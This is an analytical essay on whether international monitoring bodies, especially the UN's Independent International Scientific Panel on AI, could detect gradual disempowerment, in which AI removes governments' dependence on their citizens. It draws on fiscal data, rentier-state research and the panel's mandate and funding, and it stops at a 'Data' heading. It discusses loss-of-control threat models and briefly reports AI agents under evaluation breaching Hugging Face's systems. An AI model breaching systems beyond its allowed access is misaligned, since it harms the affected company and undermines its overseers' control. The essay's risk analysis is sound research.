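# Whether International Bodies Can Detect AI Disempowerment in Their Own Member States

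## Gradual disempowerment and the bodies that might notice it

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people could incrementally lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces human participation in each, without a sudden takeover. Six researchers set it out in a 2025 paper, and CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* presented it to a general audience in October 2026. The hypothesis concerns governments as much as AI, so the several kinds of international organisation that assess governments seem well placed to give an early warning, although they were created by the governments they would have to warn about.

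A hypothetical country some years from now holds elections on schedule and counts the votes honestly. Most of its revenue comes from taxes on a few AI companies, and software does most of the work of its ministries. Few citizens hold jobs that bring in much revenue, so the government would lose almost nothing in a strike. A large majority wants the government to reopen the rural hospitals it closed. Two governments have lost elections over this, and the third has not reopened the hospitals either.

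A team from an international organisation that the country helps fund each year now arrives for its regular review. The team meets ministers, reads statistics from the finance ministry, and writes that the elections were free, incomes rose and public services became cheaper to run. The review is accurate, but a reader would learn nothing from it about the loss of influence.

### What the hypothesis claims

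*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives two reasons why large systems such as markets and states serve human wishes as well as they do. The first is explicit control, meaning that people steer these systems on purpose, as when citizens vote, protest or take part in consultations. The second is implicit dependence, meaning that the systems cannot run without people. A state needs its citizens' taxes, work, military service and compliance, which gives its government a reason to heed them. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to overlook because "we have never seen its absence".

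Kulveit and colleagues then consider what happens when AI removes the need for people. Firms and governments that keep people in a task fall behind rivals that use a cheaper machine, so even those who dislike replacing people are under pressure to do it. As they need people less, they have less reason to heed them. Explicit control weakens too, because losses in one system spread to the others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the proceeds on shaping policy and public opinion, and the new policies let them earn more. All of this could happen even if each AI system did exactly what its owner intends, which is why Kulveit and colleagues hold that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough.

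*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that past oppression offers little comfort. Regimes have seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide, but all of them still relied on people, which left people some influence and limited how badly a regime could fail them and survive. AI could remove that limit by ending the reliance.

Disempowerment comes in degrees. In relative disempowerment, people may live well, perhaps better than before, but have less and less say. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer command resources or meaningfully affect outcomes, and past some point they may be unable even to feed themselves. Kulveit and colleagues say the process could plausibly end in human extinction, a claim that needs much more evidence than the earlier ones. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, notes disagreement over how serious the problem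 is but rates it as potentially very important.

A monitoring body does not have to settle that dispute, because the relative form is harder to notice. Destitution would show up in ordinary statistics on income, hunger and mortality, but a reviewer would see very little cause for alarm if incomes rose while people had less and less say.

### How institutions outlast influence

Gradual disempowerment doesn't require anyone to abolish a parliament. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a route in which people and institutions hand decisions to automated systems that seem more capable or efficient. Each handover may be reasonable on its own, but together they can weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions and change objectives. Formal authority then persists while effective influence disappears. A government in that position has little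 reason to cancel elections, because the results barely constrain it and cancelling them would provoke an otherwise quiet public.

Political activity could even increase. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who co-wrote the 2025 paper, told 80,000 Hours that people whose only income is a state payment might become something like full-time activists, campaigning for a larger share for their own group. A reviewer who counts petitions, marches and replies to consultations would see a lively democracy. Those counts measure explicit control, so they would miss the decline in the state's implicit dependence on its citizens, which used to give the petitions their force.

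A reviewer would have to measure meaningful agency, which Sienicki and Sienicki define as people's practical ability, through suitable institutions, to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. They write agency at time t as H(t), which runs from 0 (no meaningful agency) to 1 (strong influence), but acknowledge that the scale is uncalibrated, so nobody can yet determine a country's H. They separately define Q as the probability that people preserve or regain their agency given the process under way, so the probability of permanent loss is 1 − Q.

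H and Q can differ. If people in a country have little say today but could take it back, H is low and Q is high. If they still have a good deal of say but are dismantling the means of recovering it, H is high and Q is falling. Heavy reliance on AI does not establish that either is low, since people often delegate decisions while keeping the power to take them back. H is the better target for monitoring because a body can gather evidence that influence is falling, whereas Q is a forecast. A body that waited for proof that the loss was permanent would be too late to prevent it.

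### Observe, interpret, report

For a monitoring body, detecting disempowerment means observing a change, interpreting it as a loss of influence, and reporting it.

Observing gradual disempowerment means finding evidence that something has shifted between a government and its citizens. The treasury may draw a smaller share of its revenue from wages, for example, or policy may follow public opinion less closely than it did ten years earlier. Sudden failures are easier to observe than slow losses because they happen on a particular date. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced a full brief on the incident by 21 September. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control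 to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that human control of armed forces may shrink in steps so small that nobody notices before people have ceded authority. It proposes repeated measurement over years, as in a longitudinal study, but adds that the field first needs a formal definition of what to measure.

Interpretation is harder, because the same facts can have benign explanations. A ministry that uses AI to answer letters may be serving the public better than before. Kulveit and colleagues list distinguishing useful assistance from the displacement of human influence as a research priority, which suggests that no accepted test exists. Attention is also a problem. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, argues that when salience decides where resources go, human deliberation starts to look like a wasteful delay. Institutions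 then delegate more, people lose the skill to contest decisions, and the loss becomes irreversible. This argument is theoretical and concerns a world after artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. But a monitoring body that plans its reviews around each year's crisis already lets salience decide where its resources go.

To detect gradual disempowerment, a reviewer would also need to know how much influence the public had before AI. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, objects that the theory assumes institutions were healthy to begin with. Its main evidence on government is a 2014 study by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, who examined 1,779 US policy issues between 1981 and 2002 and concluded that majorities generally lose when they disagree with economic elites or organised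 interests. If that is right, weak public influence long predates modern AI, and a reviewer who found it in 2035 would not have shown gradual disempowerment. They would also have to show that influence had fallen from a known earlier level and provide some evidence that AI caused the fall. The essay's author, a self-described newcomer to AI safety, synthesises other people's work and claims no certainty, but the need for a baseline does not depend on the author's credentials. Without one, a reviewer cannot show that influence fell or that it held steady.

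A body reports the change when it openly states the finding, about an identifiable state or group of states, in words that a reader would recognise as describing a loss of influence. If staff observe the change and interpret it correctly but soften it in the published text to "challenges in public engagement", the body has not reported it. A body that publishes a clear warning has still detected the change, even if every government ignores it.

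Because each step depends on the one before, the chances multiply:

P(detection) = P(observe) × P(interpret, having observed) × P(report, having interpreted)

Suppose, for illustration, that a body has an 80% chance of success at each of three steps. It then detects the change about 51% of the time. If the chance of reporting falls to 20% because a drafting committee tends to remove the conclusion, the overall chance drops to about 13%, and even perfect data could not raise it above 20%.

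### The kinds of monitoring body

A monitoring body is an international organisation, panel or committee that assesses conditions in states and reports on them. Four kinds matter here.

- **Expert panels** bring together specialists to review the evidence on a subject. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 members, is one, and the experts behind the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), whose secretariat is the UK AI Security Institute, form another.
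- **Secretariats that survey countries** employ permanent staff who visit a state, question its officials and publish an assessment. The International Monetary Fund does this in its regular economic consultations with members.
- **Peer review** has states assess one another. In the UN Human Rights Council's periodic reviews, each UN member in turn takes questions and recommendations from the others.
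- **Treaty committees** check whether states that joined a treaty are keeping to it, largely by examining reports that those states submit. The Human Rights Committee does so for the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

In these designs, more independence from governments comes with less knowledge of particular countries. Expert panels can be the most independent, but they mostly assess a technology or a problem across the world, so they might never examine the imaginary country with the closed hospitals. The other bodies examine named countries, but they learn much of what they know from those countries' officials.

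### The argument in three lines

The case for doubting that such bodies could detect gradual disempowerment runs as follows:

1. As AI replaces human work, governments come to need their citizens less and respond to them less.
2. Monitoring bodies depend on those same governments for their mandates, money, staff and information.
3. So, as governments change, monitoring bodies lose the incentive, the capacity or the independent analysis they would need to see the change.

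No published work appears to make this whole argument. It combines the literature on disempowerment with research on international organisations, which has long studied how member states steer the bodies they create, though usually in relation to other dangers. There is separate evidence for each half, but line 3, which connects them, is an inference.

The three losses named in line 3 affect different steps of detection. A body without the incentive would mostly fail at reporting. A body without the capacity, because it lacked staff or access to data, would fail at observing. The loss of independent analysis would impair interpretation, for instance if reviewers relied on the same AI systems as the ministries they reviewed and adopted the same idea of good government. Any one of these losses would be enough to prevent detection, so the argument is easier to support than it first appears.

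The argument still has a gap. Depending on governments does not by itself stop a monitor from detecting problems. UN human rights bodies regularly criticise states that help to pay for the UN, including some whose rulers have never faced a competitive election. They can do this because other members want the criticism made, and because staff and experts hold to professional standards that no single government controls. Line 3 therefore needs a stronger premise, that many members change in the same period, including the ones that now protect the monitor from the rest. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail at once because they share a weakness.

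Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to expect a shared failure of this sort. They argue that competition displaces those who resist replacing people, and that the resulting loss would be global. But the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reported in July that the global South lags far behind the global North in adopting AI. For some years, then, many governments may still need their citizens while others have begun to manage without them. Governments in the slower states would still have a reason to want a finding of disempowerment, and a vote in the organisations that could make one. They would have less money to pay for it, because the states likely to change first are rich, and rich states pay the largest shares of most international budgets.

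## Why governments might come to need their citizens less

The prediction that governments will heed people less as AI replaces their work assumes that governments heed them partly because they need that work. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states developed more inclusive and responsive institutions in good part because they relied on citizens for labour, taxes and military service. A government that needs skilled workers has a reason to pay for schools, and one that needs a motivated army has a reason to extend political rights. Autocrats face the same pressure. On this account, investment in education and the rule of law helped turn South Korea and Taiwan from dictatorships into democracies after about two generations.

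Citizens provide a government with money, protection, and the people who write and apply its laws. AI could replace much of each, though probably at different speeds, and each replacement would remove a different pressure on the government.

### Tax revenue

Most governments depend on taxes on their citizens' wages and spending. This gives them a reason to keep people educated and productive. They also need people's goodwill, because no tax office could force payment from a whole population that stopped cooperating. Kulveit and colleagues expect that if AI systems come to do much of the work and the inventing, a large part of tax revenue will come from AI profits instead. Spending on citizens would then bring in less money, and taking away their rights would put less revenue at risk.

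In a hypothetical country, the government collects 100 in revenue a year, 60 of it from people's work and spending. After automation, it collects 150, but only 15 comes from people.

| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | 100 | 150 |
| From people's work and spending | 60 | 15 |
| From companies and other sources | 40 | 135 |
| Loss if people pay 10% less | 6 (6% of revenue) | 1.5 (1% of revenue) |
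| Loss if companies and others pay 10% less | 4 (4% of revenue) | 13.5 (9% of revenue) |

People might pay the government less because they strike, evade tax or emigrate. Before automation, a 10% fall in their payments costs the government 6% of its revenue, which a finance minister would have to deal with at once. After automation, the same fall costs 1%, and the government still has almost 50% more revenue than it did before. People would have to cut their payments by 60% to reduce revenue by the same share as a 10% cut once did, and the companies have gained the leverage that people lost.

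Even the 15 may be too high. If people without wages live on state benefits, some of the tax they pay in shops is money the government gave them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that redistributing the proceeds of AI, which many people propose as the remedy for lost jobs, could keep everyone comfortable but would also give the government economic leverage over the recipients just as they lose their leverage over it.

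A government could try to avoid this by continuing to rely on taxes on work, but there is a limit to what those taxes can raise. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, reproduce a formula for that limit from the economists Korinek and Lockwood:

maximum labour tax revenue as a share of GDP = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of national income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how strongly taxed work shrinks as the tax on it rises. If workers receive 60% of income (α = 0.4) and ε is 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, the limit on revenue from taxing wages is about 46% of GDP. If workers receive 10%, the limit is under 10% of GDP. Rich countries now collect about 34% of GDP in tax, so a government whose workers received only 10% of income could not pay for a modern state by taxing wages.

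For comparison with the invented country, labour taxes raise about half of tax revenue on average across the 38 mostly rich countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The OECD's *Revenue Statistics 2025* (2025) gives these average shares for 2023, the latest year with final data for every member: 25.5% from social security contributions, 23.7% from personal income tax, 31.3% from VAT and other consumption taxes, and 11.9% from corporate income tax. The OECD counts social contributions, payroll taxes and personal income tax as labour taxes.

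That overstates the part that falls on work, since people also pay income tax on dividends, rents and pensions. In a special chapter of the same publication, the OECD (2025) separated these sources for the first time, for 29 countries. Income tax on employees' earnings averaged 6.0% of GDP, roughly 70% of the 8.6% raised by all personal income tax. Applying that proportion to the wider average suggests that about 42% of tax revenue comes from employment. Adding taxes on consumption brings the share from people's work and spending to around 73%. This sum is rough because it combines averages from different groups of countries. But the average rich state still depends heavily on its people for money, and the 60 in the example seems, if anything, low.

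### The security forces

Police officers, soldiers and intelligence staff protect a government from foreign enemies and sometimes from its own population. They also come from that population, which restrains the government in two ways, according to Kulveit and colleagues. If the government does too much harm to the groups its soldiers come from, it risks a coup, or an army that stands aside while somebody else overthrows it. Individuals or whole units can also refuse orders, such as to fire on a crowd.

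AI would weaken both restraints by taking over surveillance and eventually some of the fighting. Surveillance software can follow far more people than human analysts can, and autonomous weapons could replace soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. Kulveit and colleagues add that a government might predict unrest and shut it down before it put real pressure on ministers. Protest and the threat of revolution would both lose much of their force.

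People's leverage as taxpayers shrinks in line with their share of revenue, whereas refusing orders matters only if enough people do it. A crackdown that needs 5,000 officers may well fail if 1,000 stay at home. If it needs only 50, and the government has picked them for loyalty and pays them well, refusal is much less of a threat. Somebody would still have to command and maintain the machines, so the government would probably still depend on some people, but they would be a small group whose interests might have little in common with everyone else's.

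### Law and administration

Laws have little effect until people apply them. Legislators and their staff write them, judges interpret the wording, and officials decide which cases to pursue and when to make exceptions. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this discretion keeps institutions at least somewhat tied to human values, whatever their formal structure. An official who thinks a policy is cruel can delay it, apply it leniently or resign in public.

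Governments still have good reasons to automate this work. Software is faster than officials and may be cheaper. An AI system under a government's control also does not take bribes, build a power base or object on grounds of conscience. Automating a ministry therefore removes petty corruption, but it also removes the officials who might have refused orders.

Citizens would also lose a means of defence, because they can use the law against the state only if they or their lawyers understand it. If AI drafts legislation and helps to decide cases, the rules may grow too complicated for people to use without AI. Oversight boards could continue to meet, but they might need more AI to review the first AI's decisions.

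Replacing officials' discretion with software is the part of this mechanism least certain to harm citizens. Officials have also used their discretion to turn away applicants they disliked, and software that applied a fair rule evenly might protect those people better. Kulveit and colleagues describe the danger that arises when a state removes this discretion and has also stopped needing its citizens' money and soldiers, because nobody inside the system could then resist a bad rule.

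### The comparison with oil states

Some governments already need little tax from their citizens' wages because they live on oil. Political scientists call them rentier states, from "rent", the economic term for income from controlling something scarce. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) quotes the economist Hazem Beblawi's definition of a rentier state as one where foreigners pay the rents, the money goes directly to the state, and only a few people generate it while the majority only help distribute or use it.

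A state that got most of its revenue from AI would only partly match Beblawi's definition of a rentier state, because its AI companies might sell mostly at home and the money would reach the treasury through company taxes. But Ross thinks the definition also covers many mineral exporters, whose governments capture the rents partly through corporate taxes and whose mines employ few people for the money they earn. An AI industry could be similar in both respects. It would be harder to tax than an oil field, which can't be moved, because multinational companies can shift ownership of their digital assets to low-tax countries, as Irwin and colleagues point out.

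Giacomo Luciani, who edited a founding volume on rentier states with Beblawi in 1987, argued that a government with enough oil money taxes its people lightly or not at all, which makes them less likely to demand accountability and representation. Early writers summed this up as "no representation without taxation". Ross calls it the taxation effect and adds a spending effect, in which governments use oil money for patronage that dampens demands for democracy. He cites case studies showing that the discovery of oil made rulers in Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to merchants. In Jordan, pressure for representation grew when income from aid and remittances fell in the 1980s. But he also cites the political scientist John Waterbury, who saw little evidence that taxes in the Middle East had ever led people to demand an account of how governments spent them, and who noted that heavy taxes there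 had caused revolts but not pressure for democracy.

Luciani expects untaxed citizens to ask for less, whereas the government in the invented country loses less when it refuses them. AI could produce the second effect without the first, since the full-time activists Duvenaud imagines might demand a great deal and still have less power to get it.

Ross tested the wider claim on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. Oil exports were associated with authoritarian rule, both inside and outside the Middle East, and so were exports of other minerals. He found some support for the tax and patronage explanation and for a "repression effect", in which governments spend resource money on internal security.

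A decade later Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that such comparisons confuse the effects of oil with those of other differences between countries, such as history and culture. They built a dataset covering 1800 to 2006 and compared each country with itself over time. Among 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, only eight seemed to become less democratic as resource income rose, and 19 more democratic, while 26 showed no clear pattern. They concluded that there was no general resource curse.

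Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reran the analysis with the same data. They pointed out that most of those two centuries contain little information about oil, since no country produced even $100 worth per person in a year before 1918, and only four did so as late as 1949. Until the 1970s, a handful of international companies kept most of the profits from oil in developing countries. Then governments nationalised the industry or forced better terms. By one estimate that Andersen and Ross cite, the governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

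When Andersen and Ross allowed the effect of oil to change around 1980, oil appeared to hinder democracy after that date. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democracies at nearly the same rate, but after 1980 those without it did so more than twice as often. When the threshold for an oil producer was raised to $500 per person, they did so five times as often. Andersen and Ross also found a flaw in comparing each country only with its own past. Many oil states became somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but the rest of the world moved much further, so oil's effect can be judged only by comparison with countries that lacked it.

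The effect is modest, however. In one of Andersen and Ross's models, an increase in oil income of $2,618 per person (one standard deviation) lowers a country's score on a 100-point scale of democracy by one point over five years if the change dates from 1980, and by 4.7 points if it dates from 1984. They think these figures understate the effect because they average over all countries. They read other research as showing that oil helps autocracies avoid becoming democracies but has no average effect on existing democracies.

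Later work has not settled the dispute. Lall reanalysed the data, filling gaps in it with several plausible estimates, and sided with Andersen and Ross. Ross (2013) concluded in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* that robust evidence shows that petroleum makes authoritarian governments more durable. But Smith and Waldner argue in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that any curse is overwhelmingly confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. They attribute the pattern there to survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions only from cases that lasted, and the curse disappears when they correct for it. Oil producers in Latin America have become democracies since the early 1980s, and in some places oil may have helped democracy become established.

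The date is the most useful finding for AI. If Andersen and Ross are right, oil's effect depended on whether governments captured the profits, and the existence of valuable oil alone did little. A government that taxed AI companies effectively could become more independent of its citizens. One that lost wage taxes while the profits went abroad would instead face a fiscal crisis, and might depend more on its remaining workers or on lenders.

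The evidence on existing democracies should lower confidence in the argument, since their citizens have the most influence to lose through gradual disempowerment. It does not refute the argument, because the democracy scores in these studies rate a country's institutions, and people could lose influence while the institutions stayed in place. Oil money is also a weaker test than AI would be, because it replaces citizens' taxes but an oil state still needs people to serve in its army, police and courts.

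### Being provided for and being heard

A government that can do without its citizens may still provide for them. In the high-income states of the Arab Middle East, citizens are well provided for but have little political voice. Ross took up the subject because these states had not become democratic, although countries usually do as they grow richer. Irwin and colleagues are wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman when they write that most citizens of states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman "live in abject poverty" because their governments have no incentive to look after them.

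Venezuela does not fit the claim well either. Oil revenue arguably paid for decades of Venezuelan democracy, as Smith and Waldner note, though the country has since suffered mass poverty. A population can therefore have income without a political voice, or have a political voice for a long time in a state funded by oil.

The Gulf example is not entirely reassuring. Ross cites research that explains Saudi Arabia's spending programmes partly as a way to reduce pressure for democracy. If that is right, the rulers are generous partly because their citizens could still cause trouble. A government whose AI systems could prevent that trouble would have less reason to keep paying. It might continue out of habit, decency or religious duty, but its citizens would have no way to make it do so.

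### Votes, courts and resistance

The simplest objection to this argument is that the right to vote does not depend on how much tax a person pays. Retired people do little paid work and no military service, but politicians in many democracies still seek their support because they turn out on election day. Courts can also protect people who pay no tax. On this view, citizens' explicit control over government could continue after the government's implicit dependence on them had ended.

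Norway is the usual example of a democracy that has oil wealth and keeps its institutions. In Ross's ranking it was the sixteenth most oil-reliant state in the world, with fuel exports worth about 13% of GDP in 1995, and van der Ploeg (2011), in *Natural Resources*, names it with Botswana among the resource-rich countries that have done well. Like Norway, the United States and Canada stayed democratic through resource booms, but all three governments kept taxing their people. Wages were the largest source of income tax in all 29 countries for which the OECD broke it down, including Norway. Norway's case therefore shows that oil need not ruin a democracy that already has strong institutions, but not what happens when a government no longer needs its workers.

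A better answer to the objection is that voters would still decide who governs but would have less influence over what the winner could do. In the imaginary country with the closed rural hospitals, voters have removed two governments without getting the hospitals back. A candidate who promised to reopen them with higher taxes on AI companies might win, but would then have to deal with firms that supply most of the revenue and could threaten to move it. Governments already face this kind of pressure, but it would be stronger in a state where companies supplied 135 of every 150 in revenue, and citizens would exert less pressure in the other direction. Whether courts could make up for voters' lost influence depends on how independent judges remain from the government that pays them, which fiscal theory does not cover.

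Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences, a critic of gradual scenarios in general, raised a different objection in August 2026. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) calls the account by Kulveit and colleagues technologically deterministic, meaning that it treats technology as driving events and society as merely receiving them. He does not dispute that the account contains causal links, but he objects that its feedback loops only make matters worse and that it leaves out the social mechanisms that could slow or reverse the process, such as mobilisation, open conflict and differences between institutions.

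Jedlička cites historical cases of workers resisting new technology. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of 1830 to 1834. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike over rules for using AI. He expects AI to reach different societies at different speeds, and suggests that the European Union, for example, may be better placed to absorb job losses because of its social protections. He also imagines two opposed blocs, one of people whose livelihoods depend on the AI industry and another of people it has displaced. He uses the term "social singularity" for a break in society that is caused by the expectation of advanced AI, before the technology arrives, and is strong enough to redirect its development.

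This is a fair criticism of how smoothly the story unfolds, but it does less to weaken the argument about the three forms of dependence, which Jedlička's main text barely discusses. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and he acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. People who resisted while governments still needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers could therefore win lasting protections, including rules that kept people in particular jobs, but later resistance would have to overcome the AI-assisted security forces that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Jedlička concedes that some paths may end in the kind of disempowerment described in gradual scenarios, and that a long quiet period could precede a sudden revolt.

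### Whether any state has begun to change

By late 2026 there was little sign in the tax figures that governments needed their citizens less. Total tax revenue in OECD countries reached a record 34.1% of GDP in 2024, and the OECD (2025) attributed the rise to higher revenue from taxes on labour. The tax burden on work rose again in 2025, to its highest level since 2018 for all eight household types the OECD (2026) examined. The OECD measures this burden as the taxes that workers and employers pay, minus cash benefits, as a share of the total cost of employing someone. For a single worker on the average wage, it rose in 24 of 38 countries and fell in 11.

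The pattern holds outside the group too. The OECD's *Tax revenue context* reports that, among 43 jurisdictions with preliminary figures for 2024, personal income tax revenue rose in 33 and fell in six. Corporate income tax revenue, which should grow if profits are replacing wages as the source of public money, rose in 17 and fell in 22.

Over longer periods, tax revenue has shifted somewhat in the direction the theory predicts. Between 2011 and 2023, the share of personal income tax from employees' earnings fell in 19 of the 29 countries in the OECD's special chapter, while the share from capital income rose in 18. Corporate tax grew from 12.3% of all tax revenue in 2000 to 17.3% in 2023 across 135 jurisdictions, as Il Sole 24 Ore's *Tax revenue* (2026) reported from OECD data. But most of that growth came before companies had AI that could do office work, and it has other possible causes.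 Income tax on employees' earnings also rose relative to GDP in 18 of the 29 countries, including some where the share of personal income tax from those earnings fell.

In official forecasts, a shortage of workers still reduces government revenue. An OECD working paper of June 2026, summarised by RegFollower (2026), estimates that ageing could lower the tax-to-GDP ratio by one percentage point on average by 2060, and by more than two points in over ten countries. A government that expects to lose revenue as its workforce ages has a financial reason to care whether people can work.

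These figures can rule out a large shift only up to about 2024, when the revenue data end, and AI systems have become much more capable in the two years since. They also cover only money, and a government could replace thousands of police analysts, soldiers or court clerks with software and see almost no change in its tax receipts.

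## What monitoring bodies receive from their member states

A reviewer who wanted to know whether a government had replaced its soldiers or court clerks with software would have to ask that government. Member governments also fund monitoring bodies, decide what they may examine, choose or nominate many of the people who do their work, and supply much of their data. In some cases, governments also approve the text before publication.

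A change inside member states could affect a monitoring body through its mandate, data, people, approval process or funding, even if no minister lies. The mandate and data limit what the body can observe, its people decide how to interpret the evidence, and the approval process limits what it can report. A shortage of money can weaken every step.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a good test case because governments designed it recently and argued publicly about how much influence to keep.

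### Mandate

Governments created the panel in August 2025 through resolution A/RES/79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025). They asked for one report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and allowed shorter thematic briefs whenever the panel considers them necessary. The panel must synthesise existing research, and its work must be relevant to policy without prescribing it. Gradual disempowerment fits these terms because the panel can describe a loss of influence without recommending a remedy.

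The Assembly also confined the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to the non-military domain. The panel could study software that helps police predict protests, but not an army's replacement of its soldiers with AI, even though the need for soldiers is part of what keeps a government dependent on its citizens. The panel's first report, in July 2026, accordingly left out military AI and autonomous weapons.

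Governments can rewrite the mandate too. The UN General Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms during its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027, before the current members' terms end in February 2029. A government that had come to need its citizens less could weaken the panel by proposing a narrower but respectable task. When the Assembly appointed the members, China's representative urged them to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Poorer countries have good reasons to want help in developing and using AI, but a panel that did little else would have no reason to examine how governments treat their own citizens.

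Support for a mandate can also fade quickly. The Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus, which the European Union's speaker welcomed as a strong signal, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Six months later, the United States insisted on a recorded vote on the panel's members and called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. Only Paraguay joined it in voting against, while 117 states voted in favour. Opposition from the most powerful member state did not stop the panel from starting work.

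### Money

Some payments to international organisations are compulsory. Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a state loses its vote in the General Assembly if it falls two full years behind. States face no such penalty for withholding voluntary contributions. Voluntary contributions that donors earmark for particular purposes now make up 60% of the UN system's total revenue, after growing by 70% between 2013 and 2023 (Miranda Hita, 2025, *Review of Donor-Led Assessments of United Nations System Organizations*).

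Miranda Hita, an inspector in the UN's own oversight unit, found in a review of 28 organisations that donors attach more and more conditions to their funding. Some agreements let donors freeze funds as soon as they learn of suspected misconduct, and organisations that compete for money sometimes accept onerous terms to get it. None of the 28 seemed to have a system for telling its governing body which major conditions its managers had accepted. Most of the conditions concern audits, investigations and progress reports, so the review is evidence that donors have leverage, but not that they have used it to change a finding about a country.

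Member states might be able to end a monitor's work on a topic without cutting its total funding. Suppose a monitor receives 40% of its budget as general funds and 60% as earmarked funds, and spends 15% of the budget, all from earmarked funds, on studying how governments consult the public. Members that no longer cared much about consultation could earmark that 15% for something else. The monitor would then have to drop the work or pay for it from general funds, which already cover rent and salaries.

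The UN panel is exposed to this because the Assembly gave it no new money. The resolution asks the Secretary-General to support it within existing resources and encourages states, companies and foundations to contribute voluntarily. In the July report, the panel's secretariat thanked the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private philanthropic fund, and said the panel could not have done its work without them. All three governments belong to the group of rich countries where a change would probably begin. But governments do not control all of the panel's funding, since some comes from a foundation.

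Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel did not disclose the amounts of its donors' contributions or any conditions attached to them, and did not separate cash from help in kind. The resolution requires donors' contributions to be public. A list of names arguably satisfies that rule, but it does not show whether the panel could survive the loss of one donor.

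### People

The method of choosing the panel's members was a compromise. During the negotiations, developing countries wanted a larger part in nominating experts and a loose link through which governments could give the panel administrative guidance. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Tony Oweke, who wrote it, previously represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, so he saw the talks from one side.

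The developing countries had a reason beyond control for their position, since a panel chosen without governments could easily have consisted of scientists from a few rich universities. A June 2025 draft resolution (United Nations, 2025) did not mention geographic balance in its founding paragraph, but a July draft (United Nations, 2025) promised "balanced geographic representation". Under the final text, the Secretary-General runs an open call and proposes 40 names, giving "due consideration" to governments' nominees, and the Assembly appoints the 40. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN employees cannot serve.

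More than 2,600 people were candidates for the panel. Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital office had reviewed them independently. The United States' representative still complained of "the nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the panel, the Inquirer reported.

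The Assembly then voted on the 40 names as a single list. This makes it hard for a government to remove an expert who might criticise it or one who is close to another government. Ukraine objected to the Russian nominee, Andrei Neznamov, because of his work for a state-owned bank, but could only register this by abstaining on the whole list. Neznamov is a managing director at Sberbank and chairs Russia's national AI ethics commission, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members*. Another member, Yutaka Matsuo, chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office.

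Four other members work for large American technology firms. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya, Joëlle Barral leads research at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta, and Silvio Savarese is chief scientist at Salesforce. They are from Ethiopia, France, Germany and Italy, so the limit on nationality does not restrict how many members American firms employ. The limit on employers does not restrict this total either, because it applies to each firm separately. The Council on Foreign Relations questions whether the panel can be free of industry influence, since some of the companies have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their own employees. The conflict of interest is direct for gradual disempowerment, because companies that sell AI to governments gain when ministries replace staff with it.

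In intellectual capture, a monitor adopts the assumptions of those it monitors without bribes, threats or instructions from governments or companies. An expert who has spent ten years helping ministries automate may sincerely regard a ministry without clerks as a success, and would interpret the evidence accordingly. If governments everywhere came to employ and promote such experts, limits on nationality would not help, because candidates from different countries would share the same view. The present panel is more varied. One co-chair, Maria Ressa, is a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, and the members include a philosopher of technology and a specialist in children's rights.

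The panel also depends on staff. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates its secretariat, though governments did not want the office to run it alone and asked for support from across the UN system. Nine rapporteurs from five UN organisations and three editors from the United Nations University worked on the July report. The editors answer to the panel on content and to the university on administration. The secretariat says it adopted this arrangement to protect the panel's scientific independence.

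### Data

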